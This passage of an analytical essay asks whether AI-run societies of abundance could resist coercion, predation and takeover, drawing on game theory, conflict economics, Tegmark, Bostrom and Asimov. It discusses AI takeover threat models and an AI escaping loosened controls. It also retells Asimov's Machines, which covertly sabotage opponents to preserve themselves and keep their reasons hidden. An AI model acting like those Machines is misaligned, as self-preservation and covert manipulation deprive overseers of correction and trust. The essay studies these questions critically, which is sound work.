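# Whether AI-run societies of abundance could stay stable against coercion and predation

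## What stability means for a society run by machines

Novelists, economists and AI researchers have described societies in which superintelligent machines (far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking) run production and everyone lives well without having to work. Isaac Asimov wrote about Machines that plan the world economy, and Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a civilisation in the care of artificial Minds. Even if people managed to build such a society, it might not last. Insiders might seize it, outsiders might attack or blackmail it, a more ruthless society might outgrow it, or the machines might turn on the people in their care.

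### Abundance, and who is in charge of it

Abundance means that machines produce enough for everyone to live very well without working. Some things remain scarce. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a future in which machine-made goods are cheap but land is extremely expensive, because it is the only thing humans own that machines will still buy.

Machine administrators are the AI systems that run a society's production, services and enforcement. How someone could take over such a society depends on how authority is divided among the machines and people. One machine, or one tightly joined system, may make all the important decisions, as Asimov's Machines come close to doing, and an attacker would then have to corrupt only that machine. Many machines may share the work with none of them in command, which is roughly how Banks imagined the Culture, and an attacker would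 have to win over or defeat many of them. Or the machines may have no authority of their own and carry out the orders of a few humans, such as a company's owners or a government, in which case an attacker would only need to gain control of those humans. These societies could look identical in daily life, with the same robots delivering the same goods.

A society run by machines may also face powers outside it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could be a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows because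 its followers reward each other for doing so. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar order, in which there are several independent powers and none can command the rest.

The number of machines inside a society doesn't determine whether it is part of a multipolar order or a singleton. A country ruled by one all-powerful machine is still in a multipolar order if the country next door has its own. Thousands of machines could together amount to a singleton if they reliably enforce one code.

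### Predation, coercion and stability

Predation is taking from others by force, theft or one-sided extraction instead of producing or trading. Coercion is getting others to act or pay by threatening to make them worse off. A mugging is both. A thief who empties an account unnoticed preys on its owner without coercing anyone, and a state that makes its neighbour disarm by threatening to bomb it coerces without taking any goods.

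An offer, unlike a threat, proposes to make the other party better off, so telling the two apart requires a baseline for comparison. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* reports that most of the concentrated philosophical work since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick has explained coercion through the change in the victim's situation, typically measured against the situation before the demand. That baseline is obvious when a gunman demands a wallet, but much less so in a society where machines supply everything. Suppose an administrator tells a town that it will keep delivering food if the town votes a certain way. This is a threat compared with a life in which food simply arrives, but an offer compared with having no food at all. The sensible baseline is probably what people ordinarily receive in that society, because if the baseline were having no food, a machine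 that feeds everyone could never coerce anyone by threatening to stop.

Some coercion is an ordinary part of governing. Laws work partly by threatening punishment, and a machine-run society would presumably have laws. Coercion is worrying when it overturns the society's arrangement or gradually drains its resources.

An arrangement is stable if no person, machine or coalition gains by breaking it, and if it recovers from shocks such as a failed coup or a malfunctioning machine. A stable society need not be a good one. One of the futures in Tegmark's book is a worldwide surveillance state, which he names "1984" after George Orwell's novel. Humans run it, and it bans research that could lead to superintelligence. It has no dictator to depose. Everyone watches everyone else under rules nobody can change, and in his account it lasts for many millennia. Tegmark grants that past totalitarian states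 mostly collapsed, but he attributes this one's durability to better technology. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled that his department could listen to only forty telephones at a time, whereas a modern state could record every call, email and card payment on Earth.

Bostrom likewise thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop internal challengers from emerging. He also listed the correctives that a bad singleton would lack because nothing would exist outside it. When one state among many ruins itself today, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, foreign inventions trickle in, and reformers can point to a better example. No regime has yet tested the claim about stability, so both men are extrapolating a long way from what surveillance can detect to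 how long a state can survive. Even without that extrapolation, whatever makes a good society hard to overthrow would also protect a bad one.

### Equilibrium and patience

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, formalizes "nobody gains by breaking it" as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party does better by changing only its own. This is weaker than stability as defined above, because it considers only parties who break the rules alone. For example, ten officers may each know that a coup would fail if one of them tried it alone but succeed if they acted together.

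The prisoner's dilemma is the classic example of a good arrangement that is not an equilibrium. In one version, two neighbouring societies, North and South, each choose every year whether to keep the peace or raid the other. The numbers below give the year's benefit to North and then to South.

| | South keeps the peace | South raids |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

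If North and South meet only once, raiding is better for North whatever South does. North gets 5 instead of 3 if South is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if South raids. The same is true for South, so both raid and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been peaceful.

Repetition can change this, provided that there is no known final year. In a known final year, neither side has anything to lose by raiding, so both will raid. Keeping the peace the year before then brings no later benefit, so both will raid that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Suppose instead that there is no known final year and each side follows a simple rule: keep the peace until the other side raids, then raid every year for ever. Whether the rule holds depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an actor values a gain next year relative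 to the same gain now. A benefit of 3 is worth 3*d* today if it comes next year, 3*d*² if it comes the year after, and so on.

Keeping the peace for ever is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A raid brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good as raiding when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

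With *d* = 0.9, peace is worth 30 and a raid 14, so no sensible ruler raids. With *d* = 0.4, peace is worth 5 and a raid about 5.7, so the peace fails even though the payoffs in the table are the same. Patience here depends on a ruler's circumstances as well as its temperament. For example, a ruler that thinks its owners are quite likely to replace it before next year has reason to discount the future as heavily as an impulsive one.

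The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a successful raid brings 9 instead of 5, peace requires a discount factor *d* of at least 0.75. The rule of endless revenge also prevents recovery from shocks, because a single raid by mistake starts a war that never stops. The two sides could recover if they agreed to a milder punishment, such as two years of mutual raiding followed by a return to peace. But a milder punishment deters less, so the players must be more patient, with *d* at about 0.62 or more when a raid brings 5. Permanent raiding by both sides also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so patience makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

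The most dangerous change is to let a surprise attack destroy the victim, because the argument for peace depended on the victim surviving to retaliate. Suppose the attacker gets 5 in the year of the attack and 4 every year after, since it now has both territories to itself. This beats the 3 a year it would get from peace at any discount factor, and the more patient the attacker is, the more it gains.

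Where patience isn't enough, the parties can set up an enforcer. Tegmark points out that members of a large group may all benefit from giving some power to a higher level that punishes cheats, as citizens do with governments and as the cells of a body do, in effect, with the immune system. But the equilibrium also has to hold between the levels. Citizens may overthrow a government that gives them too little in return for their obedience. That check is in doubt when the enforcers are machines, since citizens may have no means of overthrowing them.

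A machine-run society could fail in several ways. The machine administrators might prey on the people they govern, who depend on them for everything and may have nothing to bargain with. A small group, perhaps the engineers who maintain the machines or the officials who instruct them, might seize control of the machines and, through them, the whole society. Two machine-run societies might go to war, especially if each suspects that striking first would be decisive. Someone able to do great damage might extort payment without fighting. And a peaceful society might dwindle beside rivals that put everything into growth and end up holding nearly all the territory and resources. This last case is hard to fit into the definition of stability, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

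### Tegmark's scenarios

The fifth chapter of Tegmark's book is an early attempt to compare such arrangements. It describes twelve scenarios for the ten thousand years after advanced AI arrives. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses them into a list with one line for each, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Three of the twelve leave no humans: AIs exterminate them, AIs replace them gently as a kind of offspring, or humanity destroys itself before it builds superintelligence. The other nine describe societies of some sort.

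| Scenario | Who holds power | Tegmark on whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Many superintelligent AIs, under property rights | Doubtful |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI that openly enforces strict rules | Raises no doubt |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, with robots and no private property | Doubtful |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, while one AI blocks any rival superintelligence | Perhaps indefinitely |
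| Protector god | One AI that hides its existence | Raises no doubt |
| Enslaved god | Humans who control a confined superintelligence | Doubtful, above all with several rival AIs |
| Zookeeper | One AI that keeps some humans as curiosities | Raises no doubt |
| 1984 | A human surveillance bureaucracy | Many millennia |
| Reversion | Nobody; farmers without modern technology | Over a millennium, but not for ever |

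Tegmark has two doubts about the libertarian utopia. He sees no reason why a balance of power among several superintelligences should last for millennia when they could merge or the smartest could take over. He also sees no reason why machines that need nothing from humans should respect human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark replies that humans owe their existence to their DNA and still thwart its goals with birth control. Even law-abiding machines could end up with most of the land by persuading people to sell it for a life of luxury. The second doubt seems harder to answer. Patient machines of similar strength might well keep a truce in a repeated game, but the humans in this scenario have no means of retaliation.

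The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which robots build whatever people ask for and a guaranteed income stops anyone from hoarding. Tegmark objects that its technology keeps advancing. The citizens have brain implants that link them to a shared network, and he sees nothing that would prevent the network, or people who have moved their minds into it, from becoming superintelligent. The society would then turn into one of the other scenarios on his list. Reversion, in which humanity gives up advanced technology, fails more slowly, because people either rediscover the technology or go without it until an asteroid they can't deflect hits.

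If rival human owners control several confined superintelligences, Tegmark expects the arrangement to be "rather unstable and short-lived". Whoever believes they have the stronger AI is tempted to strike first, as in the knockout case of the game above. The weaker side is then tempted to loosen the controls on its AI to win, and the AI may escape.

Nearly all the scenarios that Tegmark expects to last, or at least doesn't question, contain something that can stop a rival from arising. The dictator forbids anyone to make weapons or build a second superintelligence, the gatekeeper exists only to block one, and the surveillance state bans the research. This ability is close to the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dictator's durability follows from Tegmark's assumptions. He makes it practically all-knowing and able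 to punish any disobedience, so its subjects have no hope of removing it, and he gives it a goal that never goes wrong. He doesn't separately argue that a real machine would be that powerful or that steady.

Tegmark looks more closely at a single superintelligence under human control. The AI may break out. If it doesn't, its owners still have to grow wiser as fast as their technology grows more powerful, and within a few generations their successors may want things that are terrible for everybody else. A single leader is efficient, but power corrupts and successions are risky. Leaders who are open to outside influence may let the AI change their values, while those who are closed to it fail to learn. Tegmark found little evidence in history that people can strike these balances for long. Most organisations fall apart within years or decades, and he counts only one, the Catholic Church, that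 has survived for two millennia.

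## Whether abundance removes the motive to prey on others

In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay about his fictional civilisation, Banks claims that people have little motive or opportunity for property crime where nobody goes short of material things and possessions have only sentimental value.

The claim is only about theft. Banks's Culture still has murderers, as well as a few megalomaniacs, whom it mostly diverts into elaborate games. The claim also holds best for goods that machines can replace. Nobody gains by stealing a chair if they can ask for an identical one, but somebody might still want another family's heirloom.

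Productive machines can end scarcity only if the wants of both people and machines are limited. If output rises a thousandfold and wants rise with it, the motive to take from others may be as strong as ever.

### Guns and butter

Economists have a standard model of actors who can live by making things or by taking what others have made. Trygve Haavelmo wrote down an early version in 1954, and Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas were among those who developed it from the late 1980s on. They describe this as a choice between guns and butter, although "guns" can also stand for guards or lawyers. Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) applies the model to crime, strikes and litigation as well as war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* (2007) works through a simple case with two equal actors and no police or courts.

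Each actor has *R* units of resources, such as labour, machines and energy. It puts *f* units into fighting and the rest into production, where every unit yields *A* units of goods, so *A* measures productivity. Nothing is secure. Everything the two produce goes into one pool, and actor 1's share of the pool is

*f*₁ᵐ / (*f*₁ᵐ + *f*₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how strongly a small advantage in fighting effort turns into a large advantage in winnings. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the seventeenth century had a higher *m* than the feudal levies of the Middle Ages. The share can be a chance of winning the whole pool in a war, or a division that the two sides agree on without fighting, each knowing what the other's weapons could do, and the weapons cost the same in both cases.

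Suppose *R* is 100, and *A* and *m* are both 1. If each actor spends 10 on fighting, they produce 180 between them and get 90 each. If one then raises its spending to 20, production falls to 170, but its share rises to two-thirds and it gets 113. The other actor has the same incentive, so both keep raising their spending until each spends 50 and gets only 50. Neither can then gain by changing its spending alone, since it would get about 49 if it spent either 60 or 40.

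If the machines become a thousand times more productive, every quantity of goods in the example grows by the same factor. Every temptation is therefore as strong as before, and both actors still spend 50 of their 100 units on fighting.

The algebra shows this for any productivity. When both actors fight equally hard, one more unit of effort raises an actor's share by *m*/(4*f*). The pool is 2*A*(*R* − *f*), so the gain is *mA*(*R* − *f*)/(2*f*). The same unit would have produced *A* goods, of which the actor would have kept half, so the loss is *A*/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

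*mA*(*R* − *f*)/(2*f*) = *A*/2, which simplifies to *f*/*R* = *m*/(1 + *m*).

Productivity, *A*, cancels out because raising it increases both the prize and the output lost for each unit diverted from production by the same factor, leaving only decisiveness.

| Decisiveness *m* | Share won with 60% of the total fighting effort | Part of its resources each actor spends on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 1/3 |
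| 1 | 60% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 77% | 3/4 |

Economists often keep *m* at or below 1 for technical reasons. For example, in a contest over a prize of fixed size, an *m* of 3 would lead both sides to spend more than they could expect to win. The equilibrium above still holds at *m* = 3, because an actor that gave up fighting would lose everything it produced. But Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that this kind of armed peace can't last at high values of *m*. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into winnings, so the values in the table are only illustrative.

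A thousandfold rise in productivity makes both actors a thousand times richer but no less inclined to arm. If their machines also get better at making weapons, the same effort produces a much larger arsenal.

The result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that everything either actor produces can be taken. Suppose instead that laws, locks or habits protect nine-tenths of what each produces, so that only a tenth goes into the contested pool. With *m* = 1, the share of resources spent on fighting falls from 50% to 5%, and it still doesn't depend on productivity. If a rich society is peaceful in this model, it's because property is secure, and somebody has to make it secure. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that securing property is expensive even today. In their view, law, capable states and social norms greatly reduce the costs of conflict, but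 those costs are still large in rich countries, where most conflict takes forms such as lawsuits and lobbying. They also argue that these costs far exceed the losses economists usually attribute to taxes and tariffs.

The two actors are also equally productive, which neighbouring societies might not be. Suppose one is four times as productive as the other, with *m* = 1 and equal resources. The productive side gives up four times as many goods for each unit of resources it puts into weapons, so it arms less. It puts about 42% of its resources into fighting while its neighbour puts in 83%, and the neighbour takes two-thirds of what they produce. Skaperdas compares this to the nomads of Central Asia, who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states. He warns against taking the result literally, because it can fail under more general assumptions about production, and productive societies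 have often been powerful too. But it suggests that getting rich ahead of everyone else could make a society a more attractive target without making it better defended.

Another assumption is that fighting uses up only the resources put into it, whereas real fighting also destroys things. Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021), in *Vote or Fight?*, compared countries since 1815 to see why factions seize power by force, as in coups, instead of holding elections and accepting the result. A country's absolute income made no difference, and worldwide growth in income has not made such fights substantially rarer. But countries close to the richest of their time had far fewer of them. They suggest this is because fighting does more harm to a finely tuned economy than to one that already works badly. They estimate that $100 spent on soldiers causes around $2,000 of damage.

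This evidence concerns struggles for control of government, so it is of limited use for understanding theft, and even the richest countries in the data are far from abundance. Still, like the model, it shows no pacifying effect of income itself. If the explanation is right, an advanced machine economy might discourage coups because it would be easy to wreck, but it would lose that protection if its robots could repair the damage in a week.

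### Wants that level off

The model also assumes that an actor values its millionth unit of goods as much as its first. That seems wrong for most people, and it matters a lot for whether they would attack anyone.

Suppose an actor with wealth *y* has a level of satisfaction, or utility, of 1 − *e*^(−*y*). This rises quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 0.39 at *y* = 0.5 and 0.993 at *y* = 5, and it never quite gets to 1. Its wants are satiable. Now give it the chance to stake everything on an attack that doubles its wealth if it succeeds and leaves it with nothing if it fails. With a probability *p* of winning, the attack is worthwhile when

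*p*(1 − *e*^(−2*y*)) ≥ 1 − *e*^(−*y*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *e*^(−*y*)).

At *y* = 0.5 the actor needs a 62% chance of winning. At *y* = 5 it needs 99.3%, because it would be risking a very good life for an improvement it would barely notice. An actor with linear utility, for whom twice as much is always twice as good, needs a 50% chance however much it owns, so abundance makes predation less attractive only to actors whose wants can be satisfied.

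Even for them, the effect depends on what they stand to lose. If the same satiable actor can bet one unit of wealth to gain one unit, it needs a 73% chance of winning at any level of wealth, so getting richer doesn't make it more cautious about small bets. But the extra unit adds only about a ninetieth as much satisfaction at *y* = 5 as at *y* = 0.5, so any small penalty that isn't measured in goods would outweigh it. Banks has the Culture enforce its manners by snubbing people and not inviting them to parties, which might be enough to deter a thief this rich.

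Wants can also weaken without ever levelling off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* recommends measuring large amounts of resources on a logarithmic scale, on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. An actor that valued resources this way would never stake everything. But it would accept a bet that could either double or halve its wealth if it had at least a 50% chance of winning. That threshold is the same at any level of wealth, so making the actor richer would not make it less willing to take the bet. The satiable actor at *y* = 5 would need about a 92% chance of winning the same bet.

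Actors with satiable wants may still arm heavily against each other. Suppose the two equal actors now have satiable wants and are certain to fight a war in which the winner takes everything. Once butter is plentiful, giving some up for guns barely reduces an actor's satisfaction, while losing the war would remove nearly all of it. If each has one unit of resources, *A* is 100 and *m* is 1, each puts about 97% of its resources into fighting, compared with 50% when utility was linear.

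Both sides would much rather make a deal than fight such a war. Skaperdas shows that a risk-averse actor prefers a certain share of the pool to a gamble for all of it with the same average winnings. But in his model, the two sides choose their weapons before they negotiate, and each side's weapons improve the terms it can get. Satiable wants are therefore a good reason to expect settlements but a weaker reason to expect disarmament.

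The people who build machines can partly determine whether the machines' wants are satiable. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined an AI whose goal is to make copies of some genome, up to a limit. If the limit is low, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough. If reaching the limit would take the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. If the limit is far beyond what the universe could hold, the AI might stake everything on the remote possibility that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Physics experiments don't need the whole universe, so this AI could end up fairly cautious about conquest.

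Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns the idea into a training proposal, using the same form of utility as above. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear, its makers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. With the satiable utility in Forethought's main example, about $394 would be enough, even if the AI thought there was only a 51% chance that they would pay.

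The bargain stops working once an AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid, which is likely to be true of the most powerful systems. An AI that is too easily satisfied may also prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain wage of $394. No one can safely test whether caution learned from bets over small sums would survive a real opportunity to seize power. Forethought reports early experiments in which this caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to hypothetical bets with enormous stakes. The price is so low because the AI values each additional dollar less than the last, and nobody has shown that AI systems will reliably have such preferences.

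### How scarcity comes back

Some goods stay scarce however much the machines produce. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called them positional goods, because their value depends on a person's position relative to others. In Hirsch's image, if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Positional goods include the best view over a bay, being the most admired composer in the city and, partly, land.

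Abundance can even intensify these contests. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also analyse a fight over a prize of fixed size. If a title is worth 100 units of goods to each of two contenders and *m* is 1, each spends 25 units trying to win it. If goods then become so plentiful that each contender would give up a thousand times as many for the title, each spends 25,000 units competing for the same single title.

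Much of this rivalry would be harmless, though. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that athletes compete much as enemies do, but their efforts also entertain spectators. A society can invent new sports, prizes and orders of merit, so that people who fail at one can succeed at another, but it can't multiply its highest offices in the same way. Levine and colleagues base their model on the assumption that factions can't share political power, and a society with a single government has only one to capture. More houses and food wouldn't satisfy someone's desire to rule or to have others obey.

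Other aims have no upper limit. A person might want to relieve as much suffering as possible in the universe, or an AI might want to prove as many theorems as possible, and both could use every computer and star within reach. Neither aim is selfish, and only a zealot would pursue it by force, but an actor with such an aim has roughly linear utility, meaning it values each additional unit of resources about as much as the last, so abundance doesn't satisfy it. A few such actors are enough to force everyone else to devote resources to defence.

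Banks doubted that intelligent machines would have aims like these. He considered machines that copy themselves until they fill the universe, and thought any real AI would find the project mad and, worse, boring. The argument is persuasive for his Minds, whose designers make them enjoy discovery and diversity, but it doesn't show that other designers would do the same, or would succeed if they tried.

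*Utility Engineering* (2025) has preliminary evidence on what AI systems prefer. The study scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and by how far each would help to propagate AIs similar to it, then compared the scores with the preferences of various language models. The larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power but moderately favoured propagation, with scores above 50% for some models. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and preferences among described outcomes may not predict behaviour. Still, a population with these preferences could use up abundance by multiplying, without attacking anyone.

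Digital minds, which run as software, can be copied, so this is a much greater danger for them than for humans. Suppose a society produces a million times what its members need to stay alive. If output stays constant while the population keeps doubling, the surplus per head is gone after 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That would take 1,400 years for a human population that doubles every 70 years, but only 20 years for digital minds that double every year. With enough spare computers, digital minds could double much faster than that.

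Growth in output makes the surplus last longer. If output doubles every two years while the population doubles every year, the surplus lasts 40 years instead of 20. But output is unlikely to keep doubling for ever. Even if a civilisation expands into space at a fixed top speed, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, and steady doubling eventually overtakes that.

Satiable people would lose their reluctance to attack well before anyone starved. At *y* = 5, the actor in the earlier example needed a 99.3% chance of success before it would stake everything on an attack. If the population doubled four times while output stayed constant, *y* would fall to about 0.31, and the actor would attack with a 58% chance of success.

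A society could respond by regulating reproduction. In Banks's society, each person by custom has one child, so the population grows only slowly. Custom may be enough for humans, because a few large families make little difference for a long time. It protects much less well against copying, because a few digital minds that ignore it can soon outnumber everyone else. If all but one in a million refrain from copying themselves, and the exceptions double every year, the copies will be as numerous as everyone else after 20 years and outnumber them a million to one after 40.

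A better rule might require anyone who makes a copy to give it half of what they own. Copying would then make only the copier's own line poorer. But it would also create a growing population of very poor minds beside very rich ones, and the poor ones would have little to lose by attacking. The rich would still need guards or a limit on copying to protect them.

Whoever enforced the limit on copying would probably need a great deal of power. They would have to know what is running on every large computer, including hidden ones, and be able to shut down copies that may be people with a claim to go on living. If the enforcers are digital minds, they could break the rule more easily than anyone, and might want extra copies of themselves to catch offenders. Their authority would also stop at the border unless they had something like the reach of Bostrom's singleton, so a society that limited copying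 could still be outnumbered by neighbours that didn't.

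## One machine planner: Asimov's story and the debate on central planning

A society that limits copying or protects property needs someone to enforce its rules, and the simplest arrangement is to put one planner in charge of everything. Asimov (1950) imagined a world close to this in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines direct the economies of the Earth's four Regions. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People are free to ignore the Machines' advice, but they nearly always follow it because it is good.

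Then small faults appear. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and a food plant in China has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the manufacturer to check the Machines. Its research director replies that no human could, because the Machines were designed over ten rounds, with each artificial brain helping to calculate a more complicated one. When they ask a Machine about the steel, it answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation".

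Byerley discovers that people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small movement of powerful men who resent taking orders from machines. He suspects them of trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him he has it backwards.

Calvin argues that disobedience can't cause such faults, because a Machine treats each manager's habits as data. Suppose the right output is 100 tons and a manager always makes a tenth more than he is told. The Machine tells him to make 91 and gets 100. Since the members of the Society couldn't have caused the faults, she concludes that the Machines caused them on purpose. She reasons that the Machines work for humanity as a whole, and that nothing would harm humanity more than losing them. So they protect themselves first, by moving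 their enemies out of positions of influence.

The Machines do this gently, and nobody has died or gone to prison. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, got no warning that a more efficient competitor was about to open, and he ended up in a lesser job at the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, took the blame for a cave-in, although he insisted that the Machine had originally given him different figures. The company that ran the mercury mine is selling it to local owners. Byerley calls the situation horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, since people never controlled the economic forces that ruled their lives, and now at least the Machines understand those forces.

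### How the Machines stay in power

The Machines can predict how people will react, and they run the whole economy, so they can make an opponent fail at his job in a way that looks like bad luck or incompetence. A coup needs people in important posts who can act together, and these people lose their posts before they can organise. Opponents have no martyrs to rally round or police to fight. This isn't coercion in the sense used here, because a threat works only on people who know about it, and Villafranca never learns why he is being punished.

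Calvin thinks the Machines keep quiet to spare people's pride, but secrecy also helps their predictions come true. A manager who knew that the Machine was correcting for his habits could change them. If he tossed a coin each month to decide whether to make more or less than he was told, the Machine could not correct his output in advance, though it could still move him to another job.

Calvin admits that she is guessing. The official in charge of the Eastern Region thinks mistakes have increased simply because its industry has grown enormously and become more complex. Even if Calvin is right about what the Machines are doing, she can't tell why. Machines that cared only about staying in power would remove the same people in the same way, and would be just as reluctant to explain themselves.

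Asimov assumes his Machines are good. They have the First Law, and he doesn't consider in this story how someone might remove it. In "Little Lost Robot", an earlier story in the same book, the manufacturer weakens the First Law in several robots to suit a government project. If nobody can check a Machine, nobody could easily tell whether the manufacturer had done the same to it. One official in "The Evitable Conflict" argues that false data couldn't mislead the Machines, because they reject any figure that doesn't fit the rest of what they know, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa, but rejecting false data wouldn't stop someone from changing the Machines' goals.

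The Machines also have no rivals. All four follow the same law and accept each other's results, and no foreign power has a Machine of its own. Humans don't oversee them much, since the regional officials mostly do as their Machines advise. Calvin even believes that Byerley is secretly a robot.

Even if the First Law works as intended, the Machines still have to decide what counts as harm to humanity. Calvin speculates that people might be happiest in a farming society or a rigid caste system, in which case the Machines would lead them there, preferably without telling them. Asimov later took this reasoning further in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Zachary Reger's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* recounts how two robots in the novel allow a plot that will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable, because they think humanity will be better off if it has to colonise the galaxy.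 The harm in the earlier story is small because the Machines' opponents are weak, but a rule that weighs individuals against all of humanity would permit much worse.

Asimov was sympathetic to central authority. Reger quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov wrote that someone was bound to govern him and that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. In his later novels, though, he came to doubt that an empire was good for society.

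Two other writers imagined a central system failing without any enemy. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and one worldwide Machine brings them food, air and conversation. After generations of this, nobody understands the whole Machine. When it begins to fail, the apparatus that should repair it is failing too, and the people who depend on it die. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. To prevent harm, they forbid almost every activity, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor made the instructions impossible to change, to keep anyone from turning the robots into weapons, and now he can't correct his own mistake. A planner that nobody can reprogram is safe from capture, but its designers must get its goals right the first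 time.

### Whether a planner could know enough

Asimov also assumes that the Machines can plan a world economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state couldn't plan its economy, and economists have argued ever since about whether anyone could. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner may know how to build a bridge from either steel or aluminium, but without prices it can't tell which metal people need more urgently for something else.

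In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could find the right prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board announces a price for steel, and managers treat it as given. Each steelworks expands its output until one more ton would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price if factories ask for 120 tons and the steelworks offer only 100, and lowers it if steel piles up in warehouses. After enough corrections, supply should match demand, as in a competitive market, without anyone privately owning the steelworks.

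Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that central planning schemes ignored the real difficulty, which is that no single mind has the necessary knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty. A local manager knows which machine is likely to break down next week. Much of this knowledge would be out of date by the time it reached a planning board. Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard of. When a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and its users economise, whether or not they know why. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who know the local circumstances.

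Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, after his death, arguing that a computer could now solve the planner's equations almost at once. Speed would help with one of Hayek's objections, because a board that revised its prices every second would keep up with changes much better than a committee. But the computer would still need the right numbers for the equations.

Asimov saw this difficulty too. One of his officials describes buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. They sort it into about a dozen classes but can't say how, so no one can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them.

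### What AI changes

Machine learning makes the cotton buyers a weaker example than they were in 1950. A modern system doesn't need a buyer to explain the rule. It might learn to grade cotton from thousands of samples, measured by sensors and labelled with the buyers' verdicts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI favours central control because it is turning much of this unspoken local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and because it lets a headquarters take in far more information at once.

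They make the argument with a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to make this effort, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which may make her effort more valuable.

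Suppose that when a manager who owns her café works with headquarters, a little more effort adds 1 unit of value. If she worked alone it would add only *α*, a number between 0 and 1. If headquarters owned and coordinated both cafés, it would add *λ*, which is at least 1. The parties bargain over the proceeds, and the bargaining rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager adds when she works with headquarters and 1/2 to what she adds alone. Her incentive to make an effort is then 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns the café and *λ*/6 if headquarters does, leaving out a term that is the same in both cases. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

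*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager working alone could get a fifth of the value, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. None of this applies if she can't pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, because headquarters then can't run the cafés properly without their managers. In that case local ownership is better, as Hayek would have expected.

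The number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of matters even more. With *N* cafés, of which it can keep track of only *K*, central ownership is sure to be better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

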